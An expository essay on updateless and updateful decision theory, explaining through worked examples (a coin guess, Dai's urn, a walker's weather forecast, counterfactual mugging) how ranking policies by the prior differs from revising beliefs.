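# Updating beliefs versus updating the standpoint of decision evaluation

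## Two uses of a probability distribution: predicting and choosing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose among its options. Most decision theories represent beliefs as probabilities, which the agent uses both to predict what will happen and to rank its options. New information ordinarily changes both the predictions and the ranking. Under an updateless decision theory, an agent can learn how a coin landed and update its predictions, but still rank its options by the probabilities it held before the toss.

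Suppose Ann's friend is about to toss a fair coin. He will show her the coin and ask which side is up, and he will pay her $10 for a correct "heads", $6 for a correct "tails" and nothing for a wrong answer. Before the toss, Ann plans to say whichever side she sees. The coin lands heads, she sees it, and she says "heads" without reconsidering her plan. By then she is sure of heads, but the reasoning behind her answer took place earlier, when she gave the two sides an even chance, and it also covered what to say if the coin landed tails.

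A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Ann's credence in heads is 0.5 before the toss and 1 after it. Her prior is her whole probability distribution before the observation, and her posterior is the distribution she gets from the prior by taking the observation into account. The standard way to get from one to the other is conditionalization, which sets the new credence in a hypothesis equal to the old credence in that hypothesis given the evidence. Ann calculates this by dividing the prior probability that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true by the prior probability of the evidence.

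When the coin is clearly visible, the division is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Suppose instead that the light is bad and Ann misreads one toss in ten, whichever side is up. The prior then allows four worlds, or branches: the coin is heads and looks like heads (probability 0.45), is heads and looks like tails (0.05), is tails and looks like tails (0.45), or is tails and looks like heads (0.05). The coin looks like heads with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, so when Ann sees what looks like heads, her credence in heads rises to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

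Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and Ann's can be measured in dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. At a credence of 0.9 in heads, saying "heads" has an expected utility of 0.9 × $10 = $9, and saying "tails" has an expected utility of 0.1 × $6 = $0.60.

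Ann's plan was a policy rather than an act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines a policy as a map from observations to actions. With two possible observations and two possible answers, Ann has four policies to choose from. A policy's ex ante value is its value judged from before the observation, using the prior. That value is $7.20 for saying what she sees, $5 for always saying "heads", $3 for always saying "tails", and $0.80 for saying the opposite of what she sees.

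### Where the observation enters

We can now write down two rules for choosing. Let w be a world, P the prior, o the observation and U utility.

**Updateful rule:** having observed o, perform the act a that maximizes Σ_w P(w | o) · U(w, a).

**Updateless rule:** find the policy π that maximizes Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π); having observed o, perform π(o).

An agent's evaluation distribution is the distribution it uses to compute expected utilities. The updateful rule uses the posterior, P(w | o), and the updateless rule uses the prior, P(w).

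The observation o changes the weight of every world in the updateful rule's sum, whereas the updateless rule uses o only in the last step, to select one entry from a policy the agent has already chosen. McAllister (2011) writes out the updateless rule as a procedure in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*. The algorithm computes the expected utility of every input-output mapping, without using any input, and keeps the best mapping, f\*. When an input X arrives, it returns f\*(X). If it remembers f\*, it never has to compute an expected utility again.

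For Ann the two rules agree, and the arithmetic shows why. Hold fixed whatever she will say if the coin looks like tails. Saying "heads" when it looks like heads then adds 0.45 × $10 = $4.50 to the ex ante value of her policy, and saying "tails" adds 0.05 × $6 = $0.30. The updateful figures were $9 and $0.60, exactly twice as much, because conditionalizing on the observation means dividing by its probability of 0.5. Dividing both figures by the same positive number cannot change which is larger. In general

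Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π) = Σ_o P(o) · Σ_w P(w | o) · U(w, π(o)),

provided that the payoff in each world depends only on the act the agent performs in that world. The ex ante value then splits into one piece for each observation, and the best policy simply collects the best updateful acts.

The proviso fails when the payoff in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another. This happens when a predictor, a being or program that reliably forecasts the agent's choices, acts on its forecast. In counterfactual mugging, for example, the agent receives a prize after one result of a coin toss only if it would have paid after the other. In such cases the branches can't be optimized separately, and the policy that is best under the prior may include an act that is worse than an alternative under the posterior.

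Soares and Fallenstein favour choosing policies because an agent who selects policies can always behave as though it conditioned on its observations, since doing so is one of the available policies, while an agent who conditions cannot always behave as though it selected policies. They conclude that the agent who selects policies does better whenever the two behave differently. That is correct if "better" means better ex ante. The dispute is over whether the ex ante standard still applies once the coin has landed, and DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, denies that it does. DiGiovanni sees no reason for an agent who never committed to a policy to decide as if the coin had not yet been tossed, since the world in which it landed the other way does not exist.

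Neither rule settles how an act bears on the rest of the world, and different theories treat that question differently.

- Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity as E[U | do(D = d), obs], the expected utility of setting the decision D to d by an outside intervention, given what the agent has observed.
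- Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by what they indicate, so that the best act is the one the agent would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. Its formula, E[U | D = d, obs], treats the act as one more piece of evidence.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), treats a choice as the output of an algorithm and ranks outputs, or in a later version whole policies, by the prior. *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts the idea informally: do whatever your earlier self would have committed to doing.
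- Functional decision theory (FDT), due to Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tells the agent to choose the best output for the mathematical function that it computes, on the understanding that an accurate predictor's model of the agent computes the same function. It too leaves the observation out of the condition under which it calculates expected utility.

MacDermott and colleagues treat the choice between causal, evidential and functional reasoning as separate from the choice between updateful and updateless evaluation, so EDT and CDT each have an updateless version as well as the standard one. The philosopher J. M. Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, described decision theories as disagreeing about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". He was referring to causal and evidential theories, but the description fits the dispute over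 updating at least as well.

### What the name suggests

An updateless agent still responds to evidence and has posterior credences, although the word "updateless" can suggest otherwise. If Ann ignored evidence, she would give the same answer whatever the coin looked like. Without posterior credences, she might well give the right answer, but her only opinion about the coin in front of her would be her prior credence of 0.5.

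Writers on the subject have done much to encourage both ideas. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, writes that these theories maximize over policies "instead of using their sense inputs to update their beliefs". MacDermott and colleagues describe Dai's proposal as not performing a Bayesian update on your beliefs after an observation. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT*, updating on the knowledge of which branch you are in "doesn't affect anything", because the theory is updateless. Someone who reads these sentences first could reasonably picture an agent that ignores what it observes.

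Other formulations are more exact. Soares and Fallenstein grant that there is something odd about an agent that must "refuse to condition upon its own observation when selecting its action", and the last four words limit the refusal to one task. Dai's original text says only that Bayesian updating "is not done explicitly", meaning that the algorithm need not set the probability of excluded possibilities to zero and renormalize the rest. In Ann's case, renormalizing is the division by 0.5, and skipping it did not change her answer.

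The formal versions all keep a place for the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when the observation changes from x to y, a CDT agent conditions its model on y where it used to condition on x, whereas an FDT agent switches from considering the output of its decision function on x to considering the output on y. *Conditioning on Conditionals* describes an updateless EDT agent that does not select whole policies. It declines to update on what it has seen, but it still conditions on taking a specific act *given* what it has seen. (The post adds that it is not obvious what such a conditional should look like, which is a real difficulty for that version and has nothing to do with neglect of evidence.)

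Yudkowsky has rejected the idea that an updateless agent refuses to learn. In a comment on Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he wrote that, from an updateless standpoint, learning means reacting to new information as your past self would want you to in that branch. Such an agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything. Soto agreed, and conceded that the essay had in two places caricatured updateless agents as "scared" of information. Soto had meant that the agent uses its prior to assess in advance whether a later act should depend on a later piece of information, and sometimes decides that it should not. The caricature is therefore partly right, since an updateless agent can act the same way after two quite different observations. It does so because it has compared policies that distinguish the two observations with policies that do not, and found the latter better.

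### Revising beliefs and ranking options

In statistics, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) draw a related distinction in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* between a "belief posterior" and a "decision posterior". A belief posterior is a conditional belief that follows from a joint probability model. A decision posterior is a distribution over actions that an analyst picks after seeing the data because it does well by some chosen criterion. Statisticians often call both "posteriors", and the paper is largely a warning against reading a decision posterior as a statement of how probable something is. The parallel with updateless theories is loose, since the analyst chooses the decision posterior itself, while an agent uses an evaluation distribution to make a choice. But the warning applies there too, because the numbers used to make a good decision need not represent the agent's beliefs about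 the facts.

McAlinn and Takanashi also recall why standard theory ties the two together. In the tradition of Leonard Savage, who derived an agent's probabilities from its preferences among acts, dynamic consistency requires that plans made before the relevant event agree with choices made after it. Conditionalization is the only way of updating that meets this requirement. The argument depends on varying what the agent gets if the event occurs while holding fixed what it gets otherwise. When a predictor is involved, that may be impossible, because changing what the agent would do after heads can change what it receives after tails.

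If revising beliefs and ranking options are separate matters, four combinations are possible. Here is what each would mean for Ann on an evening when the light is bad and the coin looks like tails, so that conditionalizing lowers her credence in heads to 0.1.

| Are beliefs revised? | What ranks the options | Credence in heads | Ann's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Posterior, over acts | 0.1 | "tails" |
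| Yes | Prior, over policies | 0.1 | "tails" |
| No | "Posterior", over acts, though it still equals the prior | 0.5 | "heads" |
| No | Prior, over policies | 0.5 | "tails" |

Only one of these four agents ignores the evidence, and that agent is not updateless. It is the version of Ann who keeps her credence at 0.5 and uses it to rank single acts. For her, "heads" is worth $5 and "tails" $3, so she says "heads" no matter what she sees and earns $5 on average instead of the $7.20 she could have earned. The belief that updateless agents ignore evidence comes from putting an act a into the updateless formula in place of the policy π.

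In the textbook case, an agent revises its beliefs and ranks acts by the posterior, as in ordinary CDT and EDT. DiGiovanni defines an updateful EDT agent as one that takes the best available act according to the conditional probabilities it gets from updating its prior on everything it knows at the time.

An agent can also revise its beliefs and still rank policies by the prior. DiGiovanni defines an updateless EDT agent as one who takes the act given by the policy with the highest ex ante expected utility, according to some prior. He treats how to form beliefs as a separate question from what to maximize given those beliefs, so the definition allows the agent to have a posterior. DiGiovanni adds that it does not matter to a follower of updateless EDT which update rule shapes their beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such an agent when they write that FDT prescribes leaving $1,000 on the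 table in a certain problem "even when the agent knows for sure that box B is full", which she could know only by having looked. A more elaborate example is a learning principle that Demski discusses in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. At each moment the agent obeys UDT with a prior that may lag behind its fully updated beliefs, but over time that prior must include more of what the agent has observed.

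Combining unrevised beliefs with an updateful ranking does not work in Ann's case, or for ordinary evidence in general. DiGiovanni calls the combination coherent for evidence that bears on self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Some people hold that an experience such as finding oneself awake on a certain day should rule out hypotheses on which nobody would have that experience, but should not otherwise shift one's credences between hypotheses about the world. They can hold this view and still maximize expected utility by whatever credences they have at the time. Part of their motive is practical, since an EDT agent who does update on such information will in some set-ups accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

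The remaining case is an agent that never revises its beliefs and ranks policies by the prior. This is how the misreadings describe the updateless agent, except that this agent uses evidence perfectly well. McAllister's procedure comes close to describing such an agent, because it contains a stored mapping and a probability for each way the world might run under each mapping, but no revised credence. Still, any agent whose prior gives the observation a positive probability can compute the posterior P(w | o) at any time. Saying that its beliefs are unrevised can therefore only mean that it does not treat the posterior as its opinion.

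Two agents who rank the same policies by the same prior will act alike in every decision problem, whether or not either revises its beliefs. Ann's choices therefore can't reveal which kind of updateless agent she is, and the dispute about posteriors is about what makes a number a credence. DiGiovanni describes a "pragmatist" position on which an agent should endorse a way of updating only if it uses the resulting beliefs to select actions, and those actions meet the standards of good decision-making. By that test, an updateless agent has no reason to endorse a posterior, since it doesn't use one to select actions. DiGiovanni rejects the test, holding that beliefs may be a basic feature of an agent that epistemic principles alone can justify, and asks whether someone whose entire life consisted of a single decision should therefore give up having reasonable beliefs.

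The same disagreement appears in an early exposition of UDT. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) explains that the theory is called updateless because the agent computes expected utilities with the prior rather than the posterior. AlephNeil then argued that, once the agent's strategy is fixed, questions about subjective probability have definite answers whatever the agent's decision theory or utility function. A commenter replied that probability can be defined without mentioning decisions, but is useful precisely as one half of decision theory. The commenter added that when an agent is unsure which of several copies it is, the probabilities that lead to good decisions depend on its preferences more than usual. AlephNeil admitted having no absolute justification for the proposed recipe and noted that everyone seemed to disagree on this point.

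## Predicting balls drawn from an urn: how an updateless agent uses evidence

Ann only had to name a side of a coin, so her answers revealed little about her credences. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* includes an example where the agent's output is a probability. An urn holds 5 red and 5 white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. The example, titled "Return of Bayes", is meant to show that a decision theory with no explicit updating step can still reproduce the effect of Bayesian reasoning.

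### Dai's algorithm

The decision algorithm, S, can access its own source code. It receives a string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. Its designers have also given it a list of programs and a utility function over the ways those programs might run. Each program represents a way the universe might be. If that universe contains the agent, the program calls S as a subroutine at some point.

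1. It looks inside each program for the places where the program calls S on input X, or runs some other code that is logically bound to give the same output.
2. For each possible output Y, it estimates how all the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. S cannot always deduce this, so Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" module that supplies probabilities.
3. It computes the expected utility of each Y from those probabilities and returns the best one.

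S uses the input X to identify which calls its choice will affect. If a program never calls S on X and does not depend on S's answer to X in any other way, it adds the same amount to the total for every Y, so S can ignore it when choosing the best Y. An agent that conditions on X drops such programs from its sum and gets the same ranking. The two methods can differ only when a program depends on S's answer to X without ever giving S that input, as it might if it contained a predictor. The urn program has no such dependence.

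### The forecasts

The urn program starts from a number n between 1 and 10! (3,628,800), and each value of n encodes a different order of drawing the ten balls. S gives every value equal weight. These weights can be read as probabilities or, as Dai came to prefer, as how much the agent cares about each run. Only the colours matter to the forecasts, so the orderings reduce to 252 equally weighted sequences of five reds and five whites.

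Before each draw, the program calls S on the list of colours so far, and S returns a forecast q. If the ball is red, the program adds log₂ q to the score, and if it is white, it adds log₂(1 − q). These numbers are never positive, so the best possible score is zero. A forecast of 1/2 lowers the score by one point whichever colour is drawn. A forecast of 1 leaves the score unchanged if the ball is red, but lowers it to minus infinity if the ball is white.

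Consider what S should forecast after one red ball. Of the 252 sequences, 126 begin with white, and in those the program never calls S on the history "red", so they have no bearing on this forecast. Of the 126 that begin with red, 56 continue with another red and 70 with a white. The forecast q therefore contributes

(56 · log₂ q + 70 · log₂(1 − q)) / 252

to the average score. This is greatest where 56/q = 70/(1 − q), which gives q = 56/126 = 4/9. The same calculation gives 5/9 after one white ball, and 5/10 before the first draw.

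The posterior probability of a second red, given a first, is also 4/9, since 4 of the 9 remaining balls are red. The calculation reached this number without dividing by the probability of the observation. The 252 in the denominator scales the whole expression and doesn't change where its maximum lies. The ratio 56/126 appeared because that forecast maximizes the expected logarithmic score. For any history, the best forecast is the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left.

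Dai's post includes a printout from a sample run, with n = 1,222,222:

| Draw | Red left / balls left | Forecast of red | Ball drawn | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/10 | 0.500 | red | −1.000 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 0.444 | red | −1.170 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0.375 | white | −0.678 |
| 4 | 3/7 | 0.429 | white | −0.807 |
| 5 | 3/6 | 0.500 | red | −1.000 |
| 6 | 2/5 | 0.400 | red | −1.322 |
| 7 | 1/4 | 0.250 | red | −2.000 |
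| 8 to 10 | 0/3, 0/2, 0/1 | 0 | white | 0 |

The total is −7.977 for any order of draws, because the probabilities that S assigns to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, and log₂(1/252) = −7.977. An agent that ignored the draws would do best by forecasting 1/2 every time, for a total of −10. Using the evidence therefore raises the total by about two points per urn, and the updateless agent gets this full gain.

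### Why the best policy matches the posterior

Ann's two rules agreed because the ex ante value of her policy split into one piece for each observation. The same split explains the urn, and a short proof shows what it depends on. Let o(w) be the observation that the agent makes in world w, and let u(w, a) be its payoff there if it performs act a. The ex ante value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · u(w, π(o(w))).

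Now group the worlds by what the agent observes in them, and for each observation o define

F_o(a) = Σ P(w) · u(w, a), summing over the worlds in which the agent observes o.

The value of the policy becomes V(π) = Σ_o F_o(π(o)). Each term contains one entry of the policy and no others. Since the agent can set each entry without disturbing the rest, it maximizes the sum by maximizing every term. And because P(w) = P(o) · P(w | o) for the worlds in the group,

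F_o(a) = P(o) · Σ_w P(w | o) · u(w, a).

This is the posterior expected utility of a, multiplied by the probability of the observation. As long as P(o) is positive, the same acts maximize both. If P(o) is zero, the term is zero whatever the agent does, so all acts rank equally under the prior, and conditionalization doesn't define a posterior.

In the urn example, the agent makes ten forecasts in each world instead of one. The proof still applies to each draw separately, because the total score is the sum of the scores for each draw and no forecast affects which ball comes next.

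This result is standard in statistics. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study policies, which they call decision rules and which may pick an act at random. In one of their examples, a doctor observes symptoms and chooses a treatment, and the loss depends on the treatment and the disease but not directly on the symptoms. They note that if the doctor's uncertainty is a single probability distribution, the rule that looks best before the doctor observes the symptoms cannot conflict with the choice that looks best after conditioning on them.

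The updateless rule is what decision analysts call a normal-form analysis, which specifies in advance what to do in every eventuality. They call the updateful rule an extensive-form analysis because it settles each choice when it arises. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, cite the statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer for the result that the two analyses are equivalent when the agent maximizes expected utility.

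Huntley and Troffaes illustrate their definitions with a walker in the Lake District who must decide whether to take a waterproof. The walk is worth 10 with the waterproof and 5 without it if it rains, and 15 with it and 20 without it if it stays dry. Before deciding, the walker can buy a newspaper with a weather forecast for 1. Huntley and Troffaes don't specify probabilities, so suppose that the prior probability of rain is 0.5 and that the forecast is 80% accurate whether it rains or stays dry.

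The extensive-form calculation starts from the posterior. If the newspaper predicts rain, the probability of rain is 0.8, so taking the waterproof is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 and leaving it is worth 8. If the newspaper predicts dry weather, taking the waterproof is worth 14 and leaving it is worth 17. The walker should therefore take the waterproof only if the newspaper predicts rain. The two forecasts are equally likely, so reading the newspaper and following this rule is worth (11 + 17) / 2 = 14, before subtracting the newspaper's cost.

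The normal-form calculation compares four policies by their expected value under the prior. Taking the waterproof only when the newspaper predicts rain is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. Always taking it and never taking it are each worth 12.5, and taking it only when the newspaper predicts no rain is worth 11. Both methods lead to the same behaviour and give it the same value.

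Soares and Fallenstein likewise accept that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy.

### The conditions

The proof relies on several assumptions that hold for the urn and the walk, but not for every decision problem.

- The payoff in a world depends only on what the agent does at the observation it makes there. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study problems in which parts of the environment, which they call "dependants", behave in a way that depends on the agent's policy. A dependant might be a predictor, or a twin who reasons alike. If a dependant responds to what the agent would do after a different observation, u(w, a) has to include other entries of the policy, and the sum no longer splits.
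- The policy does not affect which observations occur or how probable the worlds are. If it did, changing π would change P(w) or o(w) as well as the act. Huntley and Troffaes make a similar assumption, which they call act-state independence, and leave cases without it outside their paper.
- The agent makes a given observation at most once in each world. A forgetful agent may face the same observation twice, in which case one entry of the policy produces two acts and the payoff depends on both.
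- When the agent conditions, it conditions on the fact that it made this observation. The group of worlds in F_o contains exactly those where the agent observes o, and P(w | o) has to refer to the same group.
- The agent has a single prior and ranks options by expected utility. Grünwald and Halpern consider agents with a whole set of probability distributions, who choose the act with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The best rule before an observation may then prescribe one act, while the same criterion applied after conditioning every distribution prescribes another.
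- The agent can combine acts freely across observations. If it had a single ticket and could use it after only one of two signals, the best use after one signal would depend on its plan for the other.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes a plausible case in which the fourth condition fails. You glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and you can judge its position only to within one step either way. If the hand points to 53, your evidence is that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you become about 67% confident that the number is even, when in fact it is odd. The same happens at every other odd position, and at every even position you become about 67% confident that the number is odd.

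If you could tell that your evidence was precisely "52, 53 or 54", you could infer that the hand pointed to 53, because no other position produces that evidence. But Ahmed and Salow think it implausible that a glance could tell you anything so exact. You therefore condition on the hand pointing to 52, 53 or 54, and cannot condition on having received this evidence rather than some other. They admit that their description is open to dispute.

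### Can free information do harm?

In the Lake District, reading the forecast raises the value of the walk from 12.5 to 14, so the newspaper is worth buying at any price below 1.5. Reading a free forecast could not lower the value of the walk. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson did so in a 1931 paper.

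Ahmed and Salow explain the proof by analogy with taxes. Suppose a government wants to maximize total net income and must choose one tax regime for all fifty states. If it can instead give each state the regime that works best there, no state does worse than it would under the uniform regime, so the national total cannot fall. The states correspond to observations, and the regimes to acts. An informed agent can choose the best act for each observation, instead of having to choose one act for all of them as an uninformed agent does.

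Good assumed that the agent conditions on what it learns and then maximizes expected utility by its new credences. The argument is shorter for an agent that chooses whole policies. An uninformed agent can follow only policies that prescribe the same act after every observation, and an informed agent can follow those too, along with others. Adding policies cannot make the best available one worse, so the information cannot lower the ex ante value of the agent's best policy, provided that nobody rewards or punishes the agent for being informed.

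The two arguments differ in the clock case. Before you look, someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the number is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. Without looking, you decline both, since each has an expected value of −10 cents. If you look and then maximize expected utility by your new credences, you buy the bet that your evidence favours, which seems underpriced by 7 cents. That bet always loses, so you lose 60 cents every time. An updateful agent who knows this in advance should prefer not to look. An updateless agent can look and still follow the policy of declining both bets, so it loses nothing by looking.

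Ahmed and Salow conclude that "look before you leap" isn't always good advice, even when looking is free. They recommend making your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking only when that is a way to do so. This is close to the updateless view because it treats acquiring a belief only as a means of making the act vary with the facts.

The argument from larger sets also covers cases with predictors, because it doesn't require the payoffs to split by observation. It requires that an informed agent who ignores the information does as well as an uninformed agent who acts the same way. This is true if a predictor responds only to what the agent would do, but not if someone fines every agent that has read a certain letter, since an agent who ignores the letter still has to pay the fine.

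In a 2024 exchange with Soto, Yudkowsky said that a rational agent should never fear information unless another agent specifically punishes it for having learned something, and that the punisher should itself lose by doing so. In all other cases, he argued, updateless reasoning protects an agent from harm by information. The agent can learn a fact and still coordinate with the selves it would have been in other branches.

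Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but held that the prior has to determine in advance which later acts depend on which information. Soto's essay had already objected to learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would depend on all the facts learned. Soto also stressed that there is no rule, independent of an agent's beliefs, for when an act should depend on a piece of information, so the prior has to determine this.

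Soto's essay illustrates the point with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose you get 1 for going straight while the other driver swerves, −1 for swerving while he goes straight, and −10 for a crash. You see his move before you choose yours. If he can predict that you will swerve whenever you see him go straight, he will go straight and you will get −1. But if he can predict that you will go straight whatever you see, he will swerve and you will get 1.

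Some drivers, however, go straight no matter what they expect you to do. Let p be your prior probability that this driver responds to your policy. Going straight regardless is worth p − 10(1 − p), while swerving whenever he goes straight is worth −1 whether or not he responds. Going straight regardless is therefore better only if p is above 9/11, or about 0.82. Below that, the best policy makes your act depend on what you see. Under either policy you know what the other car is doing, and you would gain nothing by covering your eyes.

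### Where the posterior is

Dai suggests two ways S could find its forecasts for the urn. It could deduce that forecasting the fraction of the remaining balls that are red gives the best average score. Or it could use brute force, generating many random functions from histories to forecasts, computing each function's average score over all the possible orders, and keeping the best. The program can call S on 671 different histories, so guessing all the forecasts at once would be far too slow. But a search could also adjust the forecasts one at a time, because the average score is a sum of separate terms, one for each history. It would end with 671 numbers, all close to posterior probabilities, without having applied conditionalization at any step.

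With such a table, S needs only the list of balls drawn so far to look up its next forecast, so it does not have to store a credence about the next ball. It can still work out the posterior from its prior and the record by counting how many of the sequences that fit the record continue with red.

An observer who knows how the program scores forecasts can also read the posterior off S's output, because under the logarithmic score only the posterior gives the best expected score. With other payoffs, the observer learns less. If S earned a point only for naming the right colour, it would say "white" after a first red ball, and the observer could infer only that its posterior for red was no higher than 1/2. Similarly, when Ann chooses "heads" with $10 at stake on heads and $6 on tails, the observer can infer only that a posterior for heads would have to be at least 3/8 to justify her answer.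 From the urn forecasts, the observer can read the exact posterior at every draw, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, whether S stored those numbers as beliefs, looked them up in a table or calculated them on the spot.

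## Counterfactual mugging: paying when you know how the coin landed

Each forecast in the urn example affected only the score for the next ball, so the best policy had to match the posterior. In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov described counterfactual mugging, a problem in which an agent's response to an observation affects what it receives in a branch where it never makes that observation. Omega, an honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed heads, and it will never meet Omega again. The question is whether the agent should pay.

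In Nesov's version, Omega asks for the money on tails. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* switches the two sides and writes the problem as a short program, in which the agent starts with a balance of $100. On heads, the program calls the decision algorithm S on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it runs a separate routine that predicts S's output on "heads" without calling S, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100".

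### One payment, two values

If the agent pays, it ends with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. Under the prior, paying is therefore worth $4,950 more than refusing. Once the agent knows that the coin landed heads, paying leaves it $100 worse off than refusing.

The ordinary, updateful forms of CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying can't cause a prize. Learning that it had paid wouldn't be good news for the agent either, since it already knows it is in the branch without a prize.

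Let x be 1 if the policy π is to pay on heads, and 0 if it is to refuse. Measured from the starting balance, the ex ante value of the policy is

V(π) = 0.5 · (−100x) + 0.5 · (10,000x),

where the first term comes from heads and the second from tails. The second term breaks one of the conditions under which the updateful and updateless rules must agree. The agent never observes heads in the tails world, but its payoff there depends on the policy's entry for heads. Conditionalizing on heads removes this term. The other conditions still hold: for instance, paying does not change the coin's chances, and the agent sees heads at most once.

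Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. In Dai's version, S examines the prediction routine and estimates how strongly its output depends on S's own answer. If paying raises the probability of the prediction "give $100" by d, the ex ante cost of paying is 0.5 × $100 = $50 and the ex ante gain is 0.5 × d × $10,000, so paying is better whenever d is above 0.01. A predictor that is right 51% of the time about both payers and refusers is enough, because d is then 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02.

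The coin does not have to be fair either. With a perfect predictor, paying is better ex ante whenever the prior probability of tails is above 1/101, or just under 1%. The calculation must use the prior probability, though. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises the question of where the 0.5s in the standard calculation come from. They are not the agent's present credences, since the agent now knows how the coin landed.

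The calculation also ignores the result of the toss but assumes that the agent has met Omega and that Omega follows these rules, which the agent also learned by observation. If the agent uses a prior from before it learned these things, it has to consider other predictors it might have met, such as one that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Paying is then best only if the prior makes meeting Omega at least slightly more than twice as probable as meeting this other predictor, because paying gains $4,950 on average with Omega and loses $10,000 with the other predictor.

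### A side bet on the coin

An agent that pays Omega still believes the coin landed heads, judging by the bets it would accept. Suppose that whenever Omega asks for the $100, a bookmaker offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and that Omega's decisions don't depend on whether the agent buys it. At a price of c dollars, buying the ticket adds 0.5 × (1 − c) to the ex ante value of the agent's policy, because the offer comes only after heads. This is positive at any price below $1. A ticket that pays $1 on tails would add 0.5 × (0 − c), which is negative at any price above zero. The updateless agent therefore buys the heads ticket at 99 cents and declines the tails ticket at one cent, as would anyone certain of heads.

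The payment to Omega seems to reveal a different credence. The agent would give up any amount below $10,000 on heads to receive $10,000 on tails, which amounts to even odds and matches its prior credence of 0.5. The two numbers are compatible because the ticket affects the agent's payoff only in the heads branch, whereas the policy of paying Omega affects it in both.

The ticket can also be used to measure credences other than 0 and 1. Suppose Omega makes its request 90% of the time when the coin lands heads and 10% of the time when it lands tails, and the bookmaker always arrives with the request. The agent receives the offer with probability 0.5, and with probability 0.45 it receives the offer and the coin landed heads. Buying at price c adds 0.45 − 0.5c in expectation, so the agent buys at any price below 90 cents, which matches its posterior of 0.9 for heads.

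An agent that really failed to update would behave differently. The table compares three agents in the original problem after the coin has landed heads.

| Agent | Buys a ticket on heads | Buys a ticket on tails | Pays Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks acts by the posterior | Below $1 | Never | No |
| Ranks policies by the prior | Below $1 | Never | Yes |
| Keeps a credence of 0.5 in heads and ranks acts by it | Below $0.50 | Below $0.50 | Yes, if it assumes that Omega has predicted its act |

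The payment alone does not distinguish an updateless agent from one that ignored the coin, but the side bets do, because the agent that ignored the coin will pay 40 cents for a worthless ticket on tails. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used losses like this to argue for conditionalization. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, he showed that an expected-utility maximizer who plans to learn in some other way will, in certain contrived situations, choose a strategy that is sure to be worse than another available to it. The updateless agent avoids such losses in its side bets.

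### When Omega predicts the report

The test stops working if a payoff in the tails branch depends on how the agent would bet or what it would report after heads. Suppose that on heads the agent has to state a probability q that the coin landed heads, and loses $100 × (1 − q)². If nothing else depended on the report, the agent would do best to state 1. But suppose that on tails Omega predicts what the agent would have stated on heads, and takes $100 × kq² from it, where k is a number that the agent knows. The average loss is then

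50 · [(1 − q)² + kq²],

which is smallest when q = 1/(1 + k). With k = 1, the updateless agent reports 0.5. With k = 9, it reports 0.1, although it can see that the coin landed heads. An updateful agent that sees the same coin reports 1 in every case.

A report of 0.1 reveals neither the agent's prior credence, which is 0.5, nor its posterior. By changing k, Omega can make the best report any number above 0 and up to 1. The tickets an agent buys don't reveal its credence either. The updateless agent will buy a ticket on tails for 40 cents after seeing heads if Omega gives $10 on tails to an agent that would do so. Before the flip, buying the ticket has an expected cost of 20 cents and an expected gain of $5.

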